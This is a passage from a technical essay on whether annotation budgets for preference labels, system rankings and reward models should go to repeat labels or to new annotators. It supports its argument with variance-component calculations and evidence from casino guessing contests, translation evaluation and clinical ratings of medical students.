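Suppose it costs c1 to have an annotator take on an item and c2 for each label they then give it. Each annotator costs c1 + c2·n_o per item, so a budget of C per item pays for C/(c1 + c2·n_o) annotators. Putting that number into the error variance gives:

error = (c1 + c2·n_o) × (σ²_a + σ²_o/n_o) / C

When we multiply out the brackets, only two terms depend on n_o: c2·σ²_a·n_o, which rises with more repeats, and c1·σ²_o/n_o, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at:

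n_o = √((c1/c2) × (σ²_o/σ²_a))

The best number of repeats doesn't depend on the budget C. List et al. (2011) give the same rule for experiments that sample people in clusters, and recommend fixing the number of people per cluster first, then adding as many clusters as the budget permits. For labels, that means choosing the number of repeats first, then hiring as many annotators as the budget permits. The UN Statistics Division's cost model for household surveys also includes a fixed cost for the whole survey. Labelling projects have fixed costs too, but these only reduce C, so they don't affect the best number of repeats.

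The formula rarely gives a whole number, so it's simpler to ask whether one more label per annotator is worth having. Going from n to n + 1 labels lowers the error for the same money if:

c1/c2 > n(n + 1) × σ²_a/σ²_o

A second label is therefore worth collecting only if c1/c2 exceeds 2σ²_a/σ²_o. With the example's components, a second label is worth collecting when c1 is more than c2, a third when c1 is more than three times c2, and a fourth when it's more than six times c2. These thresholds are sensitive to the estimated components. If σ²_a could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07 while σ²_a + σ²_o stays at 0.15, the threshold for a second label could range from 0.5 to 1.75.

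c1 is the amount by which an annotator's first label for an item costs more than each later one. It is easy to overestimate, because an annotator who returns after two weeks has to read the prompt and both responses again, so reading time belongs in c2. If the project has to track annotators down and pay them extra to return, c1 can be negative, and repeat labels are then a poor use of money at any level of consistency.

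Training can make c1 large, but only if each trained person labels few items. Imagine that training an annotator costs $500, a label costs $2, and there are 50 items. Training then adds $10 per item to each annotator's cost, which is five times the price of a label. The formula gives a best n_o of 3.2, and the whole-number rule gives three. With a budget of $2,400, the project has these options:

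- train four people who label every item once, for a coefficient of 0.73
- train three people who label every item three times, for a coefficient of 0.78

With 1,000 items, the same training costs only $0.50 per item for each annotator, and one label from each is best.

Both options keep the same people on every item, so general leniency doesn't affect how the items rank. If only the ranking matters, the σ²_a in the cost rule should include only item-specific disagreement, which makes repeats somewhat more attractive.

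Repeat labels are most clearly justified when experts are scarce. If only two specialists can judge a set of medical responses, a third may not be available at any reasonable price. With the example's components, their coefficient would be 0.57 with one label each, 0.67 with two and 0.73 with four. The early repeats are useful, but later ones add less and less because the pair's coefficient cannot exceed 0.80. Adding people from outside the specialty would lower the random error further, but the average would no longer represent what specialists prefer.

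Even cheap repeat labels can be a waste if they barely reduce the error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* compares designs for a safety benchmark in which language models are the judges. A design with three prompts, three judges and no repeat calls had a standard error 49% lower than a design with one prompt and one judge, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats lowered it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost. People probably vary more between days than these models do between calls, so repeats should reduce the error more for human labels.

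### Averaging unequal numbers of labels

After a relabelling study, some annotators will have labelled an item several times and others once. The simplest score is the mean of all the labels, which gives someone with four labels four times as much influence as someone with one. The alternative is to average each person's labels first, then take the mean of those averages, so that everyone counts equally.

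Neither is best in general. An annotator's average over n_o labels has an error variance of σ²_a + σ²_o/n_o, and the most precise combination weights each annotator's average by the inverse:

weight ∝ 1 / (σ²_a + σ²_o/n_o)

If annotators differ only through inconsistency, σ²_a is zero and each annotator's weight is proportional to their number of labels, which gives the plain mean of all labels. If every annotator is perfectly consistent, σ²_o is zero and all annotators get the same weight. Otherwise, the best weights lie between these two cases.

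Suppose one annotator labels an item four times and two others label it once. The table keeps item variance at 0.10 and the sum of the other components at 0.15, but divides that sum in different ways:

| σ²_a | σ²_o | Plain mean | Mean of annotator means | Best weights | Weight on the annotator with four labels |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 50% |
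| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 40% |

The plain mean in the bottom row is less reliable than a mean with no repeat labels. One label from each of the three people would give a coefficient of 0.67, and the three extra labels lower it to 0.63 because they give one person's stable opinion two thirds of the weight. A project that pools its relabelling data with the original labels could lose reliability in this way.

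The mean of annotator means is the safer default when the variance components are uncertain. In the table, it never falls below the 0.67 that the same three people would achieve without repeats. This holds in general, because a repeat can only make a person's own average more precise. It is also easy to interpret because it weights every annotator equally.

These weights assume that σ²_a and σ²_o are the same for everyone, but some annotators are more consistent than others. Giving consistent annotators more weight will shift the average towards their preferences if those differ from other annotators' preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues reported a link between less variable ratings and stricter ones. If that link is real, it would have this effect, so a project that uses individual weights should check whether the average changes.

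### Evidence from people's repeated guesses

Psychologists have tested the value of repeats by asking people to guess a number more than once. Researchers call the gain in accuracy from averaging one person's guesses the "wisdom of the inner crowd". Vul and Pashler (2008) asked participants eight general-knowledge questions and then unexpectedly asked for a second guess at each, immediately for some participants and three weeks later for others. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the gain was larger after three weeks.

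*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) reports a much larger test, using about 1.2 million entries to competitions that a Dutch casino chain held in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors guessed how many small objects were in a large transparent container, and the people with the closest guesses shared a €100,000 prize. Around 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

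The guesses were heavily skewed, so the researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale. In 2013, the mean squared error was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two. Averaging guesses from different people reduced error far more than averaging repeat guesses from one person. Averaging ten guesses from one person was as accurate as averaging guesses from 1.63 to 1.96 different people, depending on the year and the sample. Extrapolating to infinitely many guesses from one person gave an equivalent of 1.59 to 2.06 people.

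Some of that gain came from learning, since later guesses were better than earlier ones. To remove this effect, van Dolder and van den Assem shuffled the order of each person's guesses. Five guesses from one person were then worth as much as guesses from 1.34 to 1.41 people, ten were worth 1.43 to 1.49, and infinitely many would be worth 1.46 to 1.57.

Their model of error has the same structure as the nested model, with a stable bias for each person and random noise for each guess. Their limit for infinitely many guesses is also 1 + σ²_o/σ²_a in the present notation. A limit of about 1.5 means the variance of people's stable biases was about twice that of their random noise. The formula for T then predicts 1.36 for five guesses and 1.43 for ten, which fits the results well.

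The good fit is weaker support than it seems, because once the guesses are in random order, the mean squared error of their average must be a linear function of 1/t, whatever the guesses are. The small gain from averaging is more informative. Averaging even an unlimited number of guesses would have left most of a person's error in place, because most of it was the same each time.

#### How long people wait

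The coefficient for averaged labels assumes that occasions are independent, but guesses made close together in time were not. The correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they entered both at once and about 0.5 when they made them several weeks apart. Averaging the two guesses reduced the squared error by 16–18% when they were entered at once and by about 30% when they were more than five weeks apart.

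van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that the temporary part of this correlation halves about every eight days. If people waited long enough for it to disappear, endless guesses would be worth 1.75 to 1.99 people. The results on delay need some caution, because participants chose for themselves when to guess again, and those who returned after weeks may have differed from those who entered several guesses at once. A preregistered replication of Vul and Pashler's experiment didn't find the benefit of delay, although the pattern in the casino data was similar in all three years.

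For labelling, this means σ²_o depends on the time between repeat labels. A project that estimates σ²_o from repeats three weeks apart, then collects repeats ten minutes apart, will get less reliability than the coefficient predicts. New annotators have a further advantage, since they can all label the item on the same day.

#### From guesses to preferences

Repeats may have an even lower ceiling for preference labels. Van Dolder and van den Assem suggest that repeats would do worse in many settings other than the casino. Everyone at the casino saw the same container, so people's stable biases could come only from things like eyesight, geometry and how they understood the task. Preferences have more sources of stable disagreement, including values, expertise and taste.

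But preference labels may also contain more noise. Under the rough variance split from Markiewicz and colleagues' study of social-influence techniques, unlimited repeat labels from one person would be as useful as one label each from 5.7 people, or from 2.4 people with the hypothetical correction for learning.

The form of the label also affects the comparison. An A-or-B choice, unlike a guessed number, discards the strength of the preference, and repeating the choice recovers some of it. In the example with 80% and 70% agreement, unlimited repeats from one person are as informative as one label each from three people when we analyse the labels as 0s and 1s. If we could observe the underlying strength of preference, the repeats would be equivalent to only 1.9 people, close to the upper end of the casino results.

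van Dolder and van den Assem still see a use for averaging one person's judgements when only that person knows enough, as in highly specialised work or strictly personal matters. Otherwise, they recommend asking other people whenever that's practical.

### Reliability of aggregated labels

The benefit of adding annotators is easier to test, because the test requires only one label from each person. Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue in *k-Rater Reliability* that researchers who use averaged labels should report the reliability of the average. Many report only the reliability of a single label, which makes their data look less reliable than it is.

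Their test case is WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs with ratings for similarity in meaning. Thirteen people rated every pair in the original study, and later researchers have used only the average of the 13. Wong and Paritosh collected 13 new ratings per pair through the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, then did the same again. They could therefore compare an average from one round directly with an average from the other:

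| Ratings in each average | Agreement between the two new rounds | Original dataset (estimated) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.590 |
| 13 | 0.940 | 0.950 |

Putting 0.574 into the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.946 for 13 ratings, close to the 0.940 in the new rounds. The formula worked almost as well when Wong and Paritosh used only two ratings per pair to estimate the reliability of a single rating. Its predictions stayed close to the observed results for averages of up to 13 ratings. Measuring the reliability of a 13-person average directly takes 26 ratings per pair. A pilot with two annotators per item can therefore be enough to plan a much larger study, if the pilot includes enough items.

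Averaging can also greatly improve the reliability of judgements that are closer to preferences. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, nine people read 50 responses about state institutions and judged which country each one favoured. Their individual agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38, but the reliability of the nine-person average was 0.85, the same value the Spearman–Brown formula gives. Both figures come from the same ratings, so the match illustrates the formula but doesn't test it again.

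Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing the reliability of both a single label and the average, in response to the objection that adding annotators to raise a coefficient avoids the real problem, which could be a vague guideline. Single-label reliability describes the labelling process, while the reliability of the average describes the data that others will use. A reader who sees 0.38 for a single label and 0.85 for the average knows that the average is dependable and that individual judgements are not.

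#### Majority votes

The coefficient applies to averages, such as the share of annotators who chose A. But many projects keep only the majority label, and Wong and Paritosh know of no formula for calculating the reliability of a majority vote from the reliability of a single vote.

A small calculation shows why such a formula would need more information. Suppose single labels have a reliability of 0.33, and three annotators label each item once. The share of A labels then has a coefficient of 0.60. Now consider two datasets that both fit this description:

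- In one, half the items have a 79% chance of an A label and the rest have a 21% chance. Majority votes from two separate groups of three annotators have a kappa of 0.59.
- In the other, the chance of an A label is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The kappa between majority votes is only 0.49.

Many items in the evenly spread dataset split annotators close to 50/50, so a different group of three people could easily reverse the majority. If A gets one vote instead of two, the average changes slightly, but the majority label reverses. Projects that don't need a single winner can avoid this loss of information by keeping the vote shares. Projects that do need one can estimate its reliability by randomly splitting a large group of annotators in half and comparing the two majorities.

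### Errors that all annotators share

Neither repeats nor new annotators remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction. In van Dolder and van den Assem's model, the mean squared error for an average of T people is:

μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T

Here μ is the bias of the whole population, τ² is the variance of people's stable biases around it, and σ² is the variance of their random noise. Adding people reduces the second term, but the first doesn't depend on T.

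In the 2015 competition, μ was large. The container held 22,186 casino chips, and the geometric mean of 407,622 guesses was 41,278, or 86% too high. Only about half of the individual guesses were further from the true count than this mean. In 2013, the geometric mean was 19% too low, and 90% of that year's guesses were further from the true count.

Preference labels can't be checked against an independently known correct answer. If the target is what the annotator population prefers, a shared liking for longer responses is part of that target. It becomes an error when developers use the labels as evidence of accuracy, or when the model's users don't share the annotators' tastes. The labelling set-up can also bias all annotators in the same direction, for instance through a fixed response order or an instruction that most people misread.

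Shared errors don't lower the generalizability coefficient, and they can raise it. Suppose that 0.02 of the example's 0.10 item variance comes from a shared bias towards longer responses, unrelated to the differences the project is meant to measure. With four annotators, the coefficient is 0.73, but only 58% of the variance in the average label reflects the intended differences. With 100 annotators, the coefficient is 0.99 and that share is 79%. Adding more annotators can't raise the share above 80%. Stanford AIMS Lab compares this kind of error to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not accurate.

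Larger samples can also make people too confident in a biased average. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports a similar problem in language models' ratings of political ideology. Conventional 95% confidence intervals, which ignored the effects of prompt and judge choice, contained the target value only 49% of the time. Intervals that included those effects contained it 93% of the time. In the paper's simulations, adding items made the conventional intervals worse, because they narrowed while the error from the shared prompt and judge stayed the same.

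To detect a shared error, a project has to vary something the annotators have in common. It could give a random half of them differently worded instructions, or recruit some from another country or platform, and compare the average labels for the same items. For questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a response is accurate, specialists could verify a sample of the items annotators agreed on most, since a routine review of disagreements would miss these.

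## When the target is one person's preference, a system ranking or a reward model

Hiring new annotators is the better use of a labelling budget when the target is a population's average preference for each item. But a personalised assistant has to learn what its own user prefers, a leaderboard has to put systems in order, and a reward model has to score responses that nobody has labelled. The same variance component can be signal for one of these targets and error for another. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers should choose among these targets before they refine their models.

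### One person's preference

For a personalised assistant, the user's stable departures from the average are part of what the labels should measure. Annotator variance therefore moves to the top of the coefficient:

(σ²_i + σ²_a) / (σ²_i + σ²_a + σ²_o/n_o)

With the earlier components of 0.10 for items, 0.05 for annotators and 0.10 for occasions, the coefficient is 0.60 for one label, 0.75 for two and 0.88 for five. The number of annotators doesn't appear in the formula, so only repeats by the same person can raise it. (For graded scores, σ²_a should again exclude general leniency.)

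Other people's labels can still provide a first guess. The table shows how much of the variance in one person's preferences different sets of labels can explain, with the best linear weights:

| Labels for each item | Variance explained |
|---|---:|
| One from the person | 60% |
| One each from 14 other people | 60% |
| One each from unlimited other people | 67% |
| Two from the person | 75% |
| One from the person, plus unlimited other people | 78% |

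Personalised reward models similarly use data from other people. One described by Liu and colleagues combines information about the annotator with coefficients shared by all annotators.

A more common adjustment gives each annotator a parameter β, which measures how closely their choices follow a single reward function:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

If β is positive for everyone, two annotators can differ in how often they choose A, but both will favor the same response. The model can represent careless annotators, but not two people who reliably prefer opposite responses. It would fit their stable disagreement with a low β.

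The coefficient also treats any departure from a person's steady preference as noise, but people may really want different things on different days. If half of the 0.10 occasion variance comes from such changes and half from error, one label explains 80% of the variance in that day's preferences. Averaging it with a label from another day lowers this to 77%, but raises the share explained for the person's long-run preferences from 60% to 75%. An assistant that should respond to today's mood therefore needs different labels from one that should learn lasting tastes. To separate changes of mood from error, a project would need repeat labels within a day as well as between days, but annotators may remember their answers from an hour ago.

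A person may sometimes have no preference until asked, as Ghafouri and colleagues suspected of people who scored the same greeting very differently. Repeat labels reveal this if the answers vary, but the question's wording or the order of the responses can hide it by prompting the same answer each time. Both should therefore vary between repeats.

An even split after many repeats could come from someone who doesn't care, or from someone who wants short answers at work and long ones at home. In the first case the assistant can ignore the item, but in the second it should learn when to give each kind of answer. A-or-B labels alone don't distinguish the two cases, so annotators would also have to report the situation they had in mind or how strongly they felt.

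### Ranking systems

When the systems are the object of measurement, items become a source of error, because a system may happen to do well on the chosen items. If n_a annotators each rate every system on the same n_i items, the error variance of a system's average, for ranking purposes, is:

error = σ²_sa/n_a + σ²_si/n_i + σ²_res/(n_a·n_i)

Here σ²_sa is the variance from annotators favouring different systems, σ²_si is the variance from systems doing better on different items, and σ²_res is the remaining variance, including most occasion variance. Adding items reduces the last two terms but not the first.

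*Two Emojis of Difference* shows how much that first term can matter. Its three annotators, all Bangla speakers, rated eight language models' emojis for 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings in total. The two annotator components described earlier, leniency and reactions to particular sentences, made up about 52% of the variance from random sources, and the residual made up another 32.6%. Differences between the models made up 0.7% of the total sum of squares.

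None of the 52% affects the ranking, because every annotator rated all eight systems on every sentence. A lenient annotator, or one who disliked a particular sentence, moved all eight scores together. The paper's mean squares give a system-by-annotator variance of (20.25 − 0.64)/290, or about 0.068, which is only 3.5% of the random variance. Yet even after it is divided by three annotators, it makes up about 96% of the error in a system's average. The residual contributes about 3%, so even a large number of repeat ratings from the same three people would barely have reduced the error in the average.

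The usual statistical test misses this problem. Tested against the residual, the differences between systems are significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶), and 19 of the 28 pairs of systems differ significantly in tests across items. Tested against the system-by-annotator variation, the differences are not significant overall (p = 0.76) or for any pair. The first set of results applies to these three annotators, and the second is needed to judge whether other Bangla speakers would rank the systems the same way.

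The paper calculates a coefficient of 0.336 for the ranking and estimates that 27 annotators would raise it to 0.80. Both figures are probably too favourable, because they match a calculation that treats the spread of the systems' observed averages as their true variance, although part of that spread comes from annotator disagreement. The standard estimate of the true variance subtracts that part and gives roughly (11.85 − 20.25)/870, or −0.01, which makes the coefficient zero. Three annotators are too few for a precise estimate, so this doesn't prove that the systems are equally good. With normally distributed effects, the 95% interval for the coefficient would reach up to about 0.63. Unlimited sentences would raise the paper's figure of 0.336 only to about 0.35.

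Claude-3-Haiku ranks third with all three annotators, but first, fourth or last when one is left out, depending on which one. Gemma-3-27B stays first in one of these three cases, contrary to the abstract's claim that removing any annotator changes the winner.

The three annotators disagreed partly about the length of the emoji strings. Each extra emoji raised one annotator's rating by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, and had no clear effect on the third's. Since nobody rated the same output twice, the study can't show whether the preference for longer strings would have lasted until the following week.

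### More items or more annotators

Advice from machine translation research seems to be the opposite. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend rating each item once and spending the rest of the budget on new items. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments from 181 documents, covering 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three professional translators, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, marked the errors in each document.

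The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They counted a ranking as stable if every significant difference in one simulated study had the same direction in another. Rankings were consistently more stable when studies used one rating for each of n documents than when they used two ratings for each of n/2 documents.

The two findings are compatible because the number of annotators per item is different from the number in the whole study. A project can have one person rate each item and still spread the items over dozens of people. The components from the emoji study show the effect of each choice. All the designs below use 6,960 ratings, and every annotator rates all eight systems on a sentence:

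| Annotators in the study | Sentences | Annotators per sentence | Times each rates it | Error variance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 145 | 3 | 2 | 0.0239 |
| 3 | 290 | 3 | 1 | 0.0236 |
| 3 | 870 | 1 | 1 | 0.0234 |
| 30 | 290 | 3 | 1 | 0.0033 |
| 30 | 870 | 1 | 1 | 0.0031 |

The top row gives the best case for repeats because it treats the entire residual as occasion variance. Going from three annotators to 30 removes most of the error, while using one annotator per sentence instead of three reduces it only slightly. These values depend on a system-by-annotator variance estimated from three people, but the order of the designs doesn't.

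Riley and colleagues also found that the same annotator should rate all the systems' outputs for a document. For English–German, this roughly doubled stability compared with unrestricted assignment. This assignment works for the same reason that leniency cancelled out in the emoji study.

Their translators agreed far more about the systems than the emoji annotators did. The rank correlation between two translators' orderings (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese, while the three correlations in the emoji study were −0.36, 0.00 and 0.07. With so much agreement, six or seven translators may be enough. But the simulated studies all drew on the same translators, so their stability doesn't show how the ranking would change with a new team.

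Pandita and Welty tested what happens when an analysis ignores who gave which label. They used three datasets of safety, toxicity and offensiveness ratings, including one in which 123 people rated all 350 conversations. To find how many human labels a test needs to identify the better of two models, they simulated both from these ratings. One model reproduced people's labels, and the other did the same but with a fraction of its labels changed at random.

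Ignoring annotators' identities makes a comparison look more certain than it is. One version of the simulation drew a set of annotators and used it for every conversation. Another drew annotators separately for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one. With 30% of the worse model's labels changed and a budget of 5,000 human labels, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 in the first version and 0.019 in the second. For the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, preserving the batches raised the required budget for accuracy from 500 labels to 2,500.

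The best number of labels per item depended on the measure. With the toxicity batches, one label per comment was best for accuracy against the majority label, but 20 were best for the average difference between the model's and people's label distributions, since a single label can't show that people split 60/40 on a comment. Pandita and Welty also cite earlier simulations by their group in which more labels per item usually beat more items, the reverse of the translation result. Riley and colleagues needed only each system's average, in which errors on individual documents cancel out. Errors in an item's label distribution don't cancel in the same way, because the measure counts a difference in either direction as a mismatch. The higher label counts involve drawing some people's ratings more than once, so they only roughly substitute for real groups of that size.

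### A second label or a new pair

A project that trains a reward model has to choose between another label for an old pair and a first label for a new one. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied this choice for ordinary classification. A new example costs C_U to prepare and C_L to label, while another label for an existing example costs only C_L. They trained decision trees on 12 datasets with simulated labelling errors. If each label is correct with probability p, the majority of three is correct with probability:

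p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, or from 90% to 97%. Extra labels could considerably improve the trained model when single labels were noisy and examples were expensive to prepare. Relabelling carefully chosen examples was generally better than relabelling all of them.

Two assumptions limit how far this applies to preferences: labels are equally likely to be wrong for every example, and each labeller labels an example only once, so an extra label always comes from someone new. If 55% of people prefer response A, there may be no error to correct, and a majority of three labellers will choose A only 57% of the time.

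The variance components give a rough rule for preference labels. Suppose the reward model needs to learn how often people prefer short answers to long ones, and does so by averaging labels over many such pairs. Differences between the pairs are now error too. With the example's components and different annotators for every pair, N labels give these error variances:

| How the project uses N labels | Error variance |
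|---|---:|
| N pairs, one label each | 0.25/N |
| N/2 pairs, two annotators each | 0.35/N |
| N/2 pairs, one annotator twice | 0.40/N |

Labelling new pairs is best if every label costs the same and pairs are free. A second annotator becomes worthwhile when preparing a pair costs more than 1.33 times as much as a label, and a repeat by the same annotator becomes worthwhile when preparing a pair costs more than three times as much as a label. Most projects will be below both thresholds, because a language model can usually produce two responses to an existing prompt cheaply. Prompts written by specialists, or responses that take hours of computing, could raise the cost of a pair above them.

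But real reward models do more than average their labels. Sheng and colleagues found cases where relabelling existing examples worked better than labelling new ones even when new examples cost nothing to prepare, which can't happen in the calculation above. This is probably because decision trees can fit individual wrong labels. Large neural networks can also memorise them, so cleaner labels might help a reward model more than we'd expect from the variances.

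Nobody seems to have run the direct comparison on human preference data, and the nearest recent studies address slightly different questions. Forhad and Shi (*Deep Active Re-Labeling*, 2026) spent 20% of a fixed labelling budget on second labels from the same simulated annotator in classification tasks. When both the original examples and the ones to relabel were chosen at random, relabelling made very little difference. We should expect this if the new label replaces the old one, because an annotator who is wrong 10% of the time will also be wrong on 10% of the replacements. Their method did better by using the model to pick out suspicious labels.

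Forhad and Shi argue that asking one annotator repeatedly is equivalent to asking several. This is true only if annotator variance is zero, which follows from the coefficient for averaged labels given earlier.

Relabeling only suspicious labels is also risky when the labels are preferences. Suppose annotators choose at random on a set of pairs, and half of their labels contradict the model. If the project relabels only those and half of them switch, 75% of all the labels will agree with the model, although nobody's preference has changed. The project can avoid this bias by keeping both the original and repeat labels and also relabeling a random sample of the labels that weren't suspicious. It can then use the repeats to tell whether a surprising label was a slip or a minority view.

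*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives evidence that more pairs don't always help. Adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to its starting set gave almost no improvement, while performance rose steadily with curated data. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on only 290,000 curated pairs, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion. But curation changes both which pairs enter the training set and how accurate their labels are, so the result can't be credited to second labels.

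It would also be a mistake to discard close pairs, or to spend the relabelling budget on them simply because their labels look inconsistent. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), however, found in simulations that reward models did worse as more comparisons became ambiguous, and suggests that filtering out such comparisons may be necessary. The simulations made comparisons ambiguous by replacing the true chance of preferring a response with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6, which cut the link between the label and the responses' quality. Real annotators may split evenly because two responses are about equally good, and a reward model should learn that. In the standard model that Liu and colleagues describe, the information from a label is proportional to π(1 − π) for a given difference in the responses' features, where π is the chance of choosing A,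 so it is greatest when the annotator is undecided.

The existing MultiPref dataset could settle part of the question. It has 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models on MultiPref using one randomly chosen label per comparison, to imitate ordinary data collection. With the unused labels, researchers could train one reward model on 4,000 pairs with one label each and another on 2,000 pairs with two, then test both on the majority labels for other pairs. To include repeats by the same annotator, they would have to ask some of the original 227 annotators to label their pairs again.

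## Comparison with clinical rating

Medical school records contain both repeat ratings by the same person and ratings by different people, a combination that MultiPref lacks. Teaching doctors often rate the same student after each of several shifts, and each student works with several doctors. Earlier analyses of clinical ratings used a different rater for every occasion, which mixed rater variance with occasion variance. Kreiter, Wilson and colleagues (2016) estimated the two separately in *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*.

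### Students rated after each shift

From 2012 to 2014, 592 medical students in Indiana completed an emergency medicine clerkship, a period of supervised clinical work. Their supervisors filled in a form with seven items on five-point scales, usually at the end of a shift. 411 raters gave 9,423 ratings. The average student received 15.9 ratings from 7.6 raters.

Kreiter and colleagues analysed a balanced sample of 299 students, with three randomly chosen raters per student and two ratings from each. Students take the place of items in the nested model:

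| Source | Variance component | Standard error | Share in the paper | Share calculated from the components |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Student | 0.0996 | 0.0164 | 23% | 24% |
| Rater | 0.2346 | 0.0158 | 59% | 57% |
| Occasion | 0.0759 | 0.0036 | 18% | 19% |

The paper's percentages don't quite match its variance components, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusions. Rater variance is about three times occasion variance and more than twice the variance between students, so scores depended more on the rater than on the student being rated.

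The standard errors are probably too small, because the nested model treats the sample's 897 student-rater pairings as 897 different raters, when there were only 411.

In the D study, one rating has a coefficient of 0.24. Ten ratings from one rater raise it only to 0.29, while one rating from each of ten raters gives 0.76. Even unlimited ratings from one rater would be only as reliable as single ratings from 1.3 raters, compared with three raters in the earlier preference example.

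The components also show how much the repeat ratings added. If each student's 15.9 ratings came evenly from 7.6 raters, their average would have a coefficient of about 0.74. Keeping only one rating from each rater would lower it to 0.71. If sixteen raters each gave one rating, the coefficient would be 0.84, with almost the same number of forms as in the first case.

### Predicted and observed reliability

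Kreiter and colleagues also compared one rating per rater with two in real data. They drew four random samples for each number of raters from two to six and calculated coefficient alpha, a classical estimate of the reliability of an average. The observed values below are averages over those samples, and the predictions come from the variance components:

| Raters per student | Students | One rating each: predicted | One rating each: observed | Two ratings each: predicted | Two ratings each: observed |
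|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 423 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 299 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 190 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 92 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 41 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A second rating from every rater raised reliability by about 0.03, as the variance components predict. Collecting those ratings from new raters instead would have raised it much more. Four ratings had an observed reliability of 0.39 when they came from two raters and 0.51 when they came from four. This comparison is rough because fewer students had four suitable raters. The check also reuses ratings from the same clerkship, so it can't show whether the components would be similar elsewhere.

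Kreiter and colleagues suggest that it may be more efficient for each supervisor to rate a student once, at the end of their time together. That seems sensible, but their data come from ratings of separate shifts. A final rating could be better than a typical shift rating if the supervisor considers everything they have seen, or worse if they mostly remember the last shift.

### Averaging ratings and paying for repeats

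When some raters have rated a student more often than others, Kreiter and colleagues recommend averaging each rater's scores first and then averaging across raters. They didn't test this against a plain mean of all the ratings, but their variance components support it. Suppose one rater gives a student four ratings and two others give one each. The plain mean has a reliability coefficient of 0.43, lower than the 0.49 if all three raters gave one rating each. Averaging within raters first gives 0.51.

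The best possible weights would hardly improve on that. With these variance components, a rater who has given ten ratings should count only 1.28 times as much as a rater who has given one.

By the cost rule for repeat labels, a second rating from the same rater is worthwhile only if the fixed cost of adding a rater is more than 2 × 0.2346/0.0759, or about 6.2, times the cost of a rating. If a form takes three minutes to complete, adding a new rater would have to take almost 19 minutes of extra work before a repeat became the better choice. Few labelling projects have fixed costs that high for each item, so if the same ratio applied to preference labels, projects should almost never buy repeats.

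### How a new shift differs from a second label

There is reason to doubt that the clinical ratio applies to preference labels. Each clinical occasion brings a new shift and new patients, and the student may really perform better or worse, whereas a labelled text stays the same. Clinical occasion variance therefore includes changes in the thing being rated, which should make it larger than the occasion variance in labels.

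The effect was small, and Kreiter and colleagues take this as evidence against "case specificity", the idea that ratings of a student correlate weakly because performance depends on the particular case. Their data suggest that cases had a modest effect on these scores. But a shift probably includes several patients, so each rating may have averaged out some of the differences between cases.

A supervisor who rates a student again knows the student, remembers the last shift and may remember the score. If a first impression carries over to later ratings, the estimate of occasion variance will be too low. An annotator who labels hundreds of unrelated texts is less likely to remember earlier judgments.

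In *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, observers' agreement with their own earlier readings of breast ultrasound images fell as the interval between readings grew, from a kappa of 0.77 at one month to 0.66 at two months and 0.56 at three. If we treat kappa as a variance share, the occasion share rises from 23% to 44%. Fading memory could explain this, but so could a gradual change in how the observers read the images, since the three-month figure compares the first reading with the last.

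The clinical scores are also averages of up to seven items, while a preference label is often a single choice. Averaging removes some of the error, so a single item could have up to seven times the occasion variance, or about 0.53, if errors were independent between items. The true figure is probably lower, because a supervisor in a generous mood is likely to raise several items at once.

Turning a graded score into a two-way choice adds noise. Suppose we record only whether each clinical score is above or below the average, and the underlying effects are normally distributed. Raters would then agree with themselves 80% of the time and with each other 58% of the time. The share of variance due to students would fall from 24% to 16% and the share due to raters from 57% to 45%, while the share due to occasions would rise from 19% to 39%. The cost threshold for a second rating would fall from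 6.2 to 2.3, even though the raters' underlying judgements would not change.

Real preference labels may be less consistent than that. The ten participants who repeated their choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the same response 68% of the time, although some of those who changed their answer may have switched to a tie.

### Leniency and disagreement about particular students

Kreiter and colleagues' nested design, like nested preference data, can't separate leniency from disagreement about particular students. They worry more about disagreement, because it could mean that raters are judging different things or reacting to a student's personality. If an irrelevant trait influences all raters in the same direction but to different degrees, part of its effect will count as a true difference between students.

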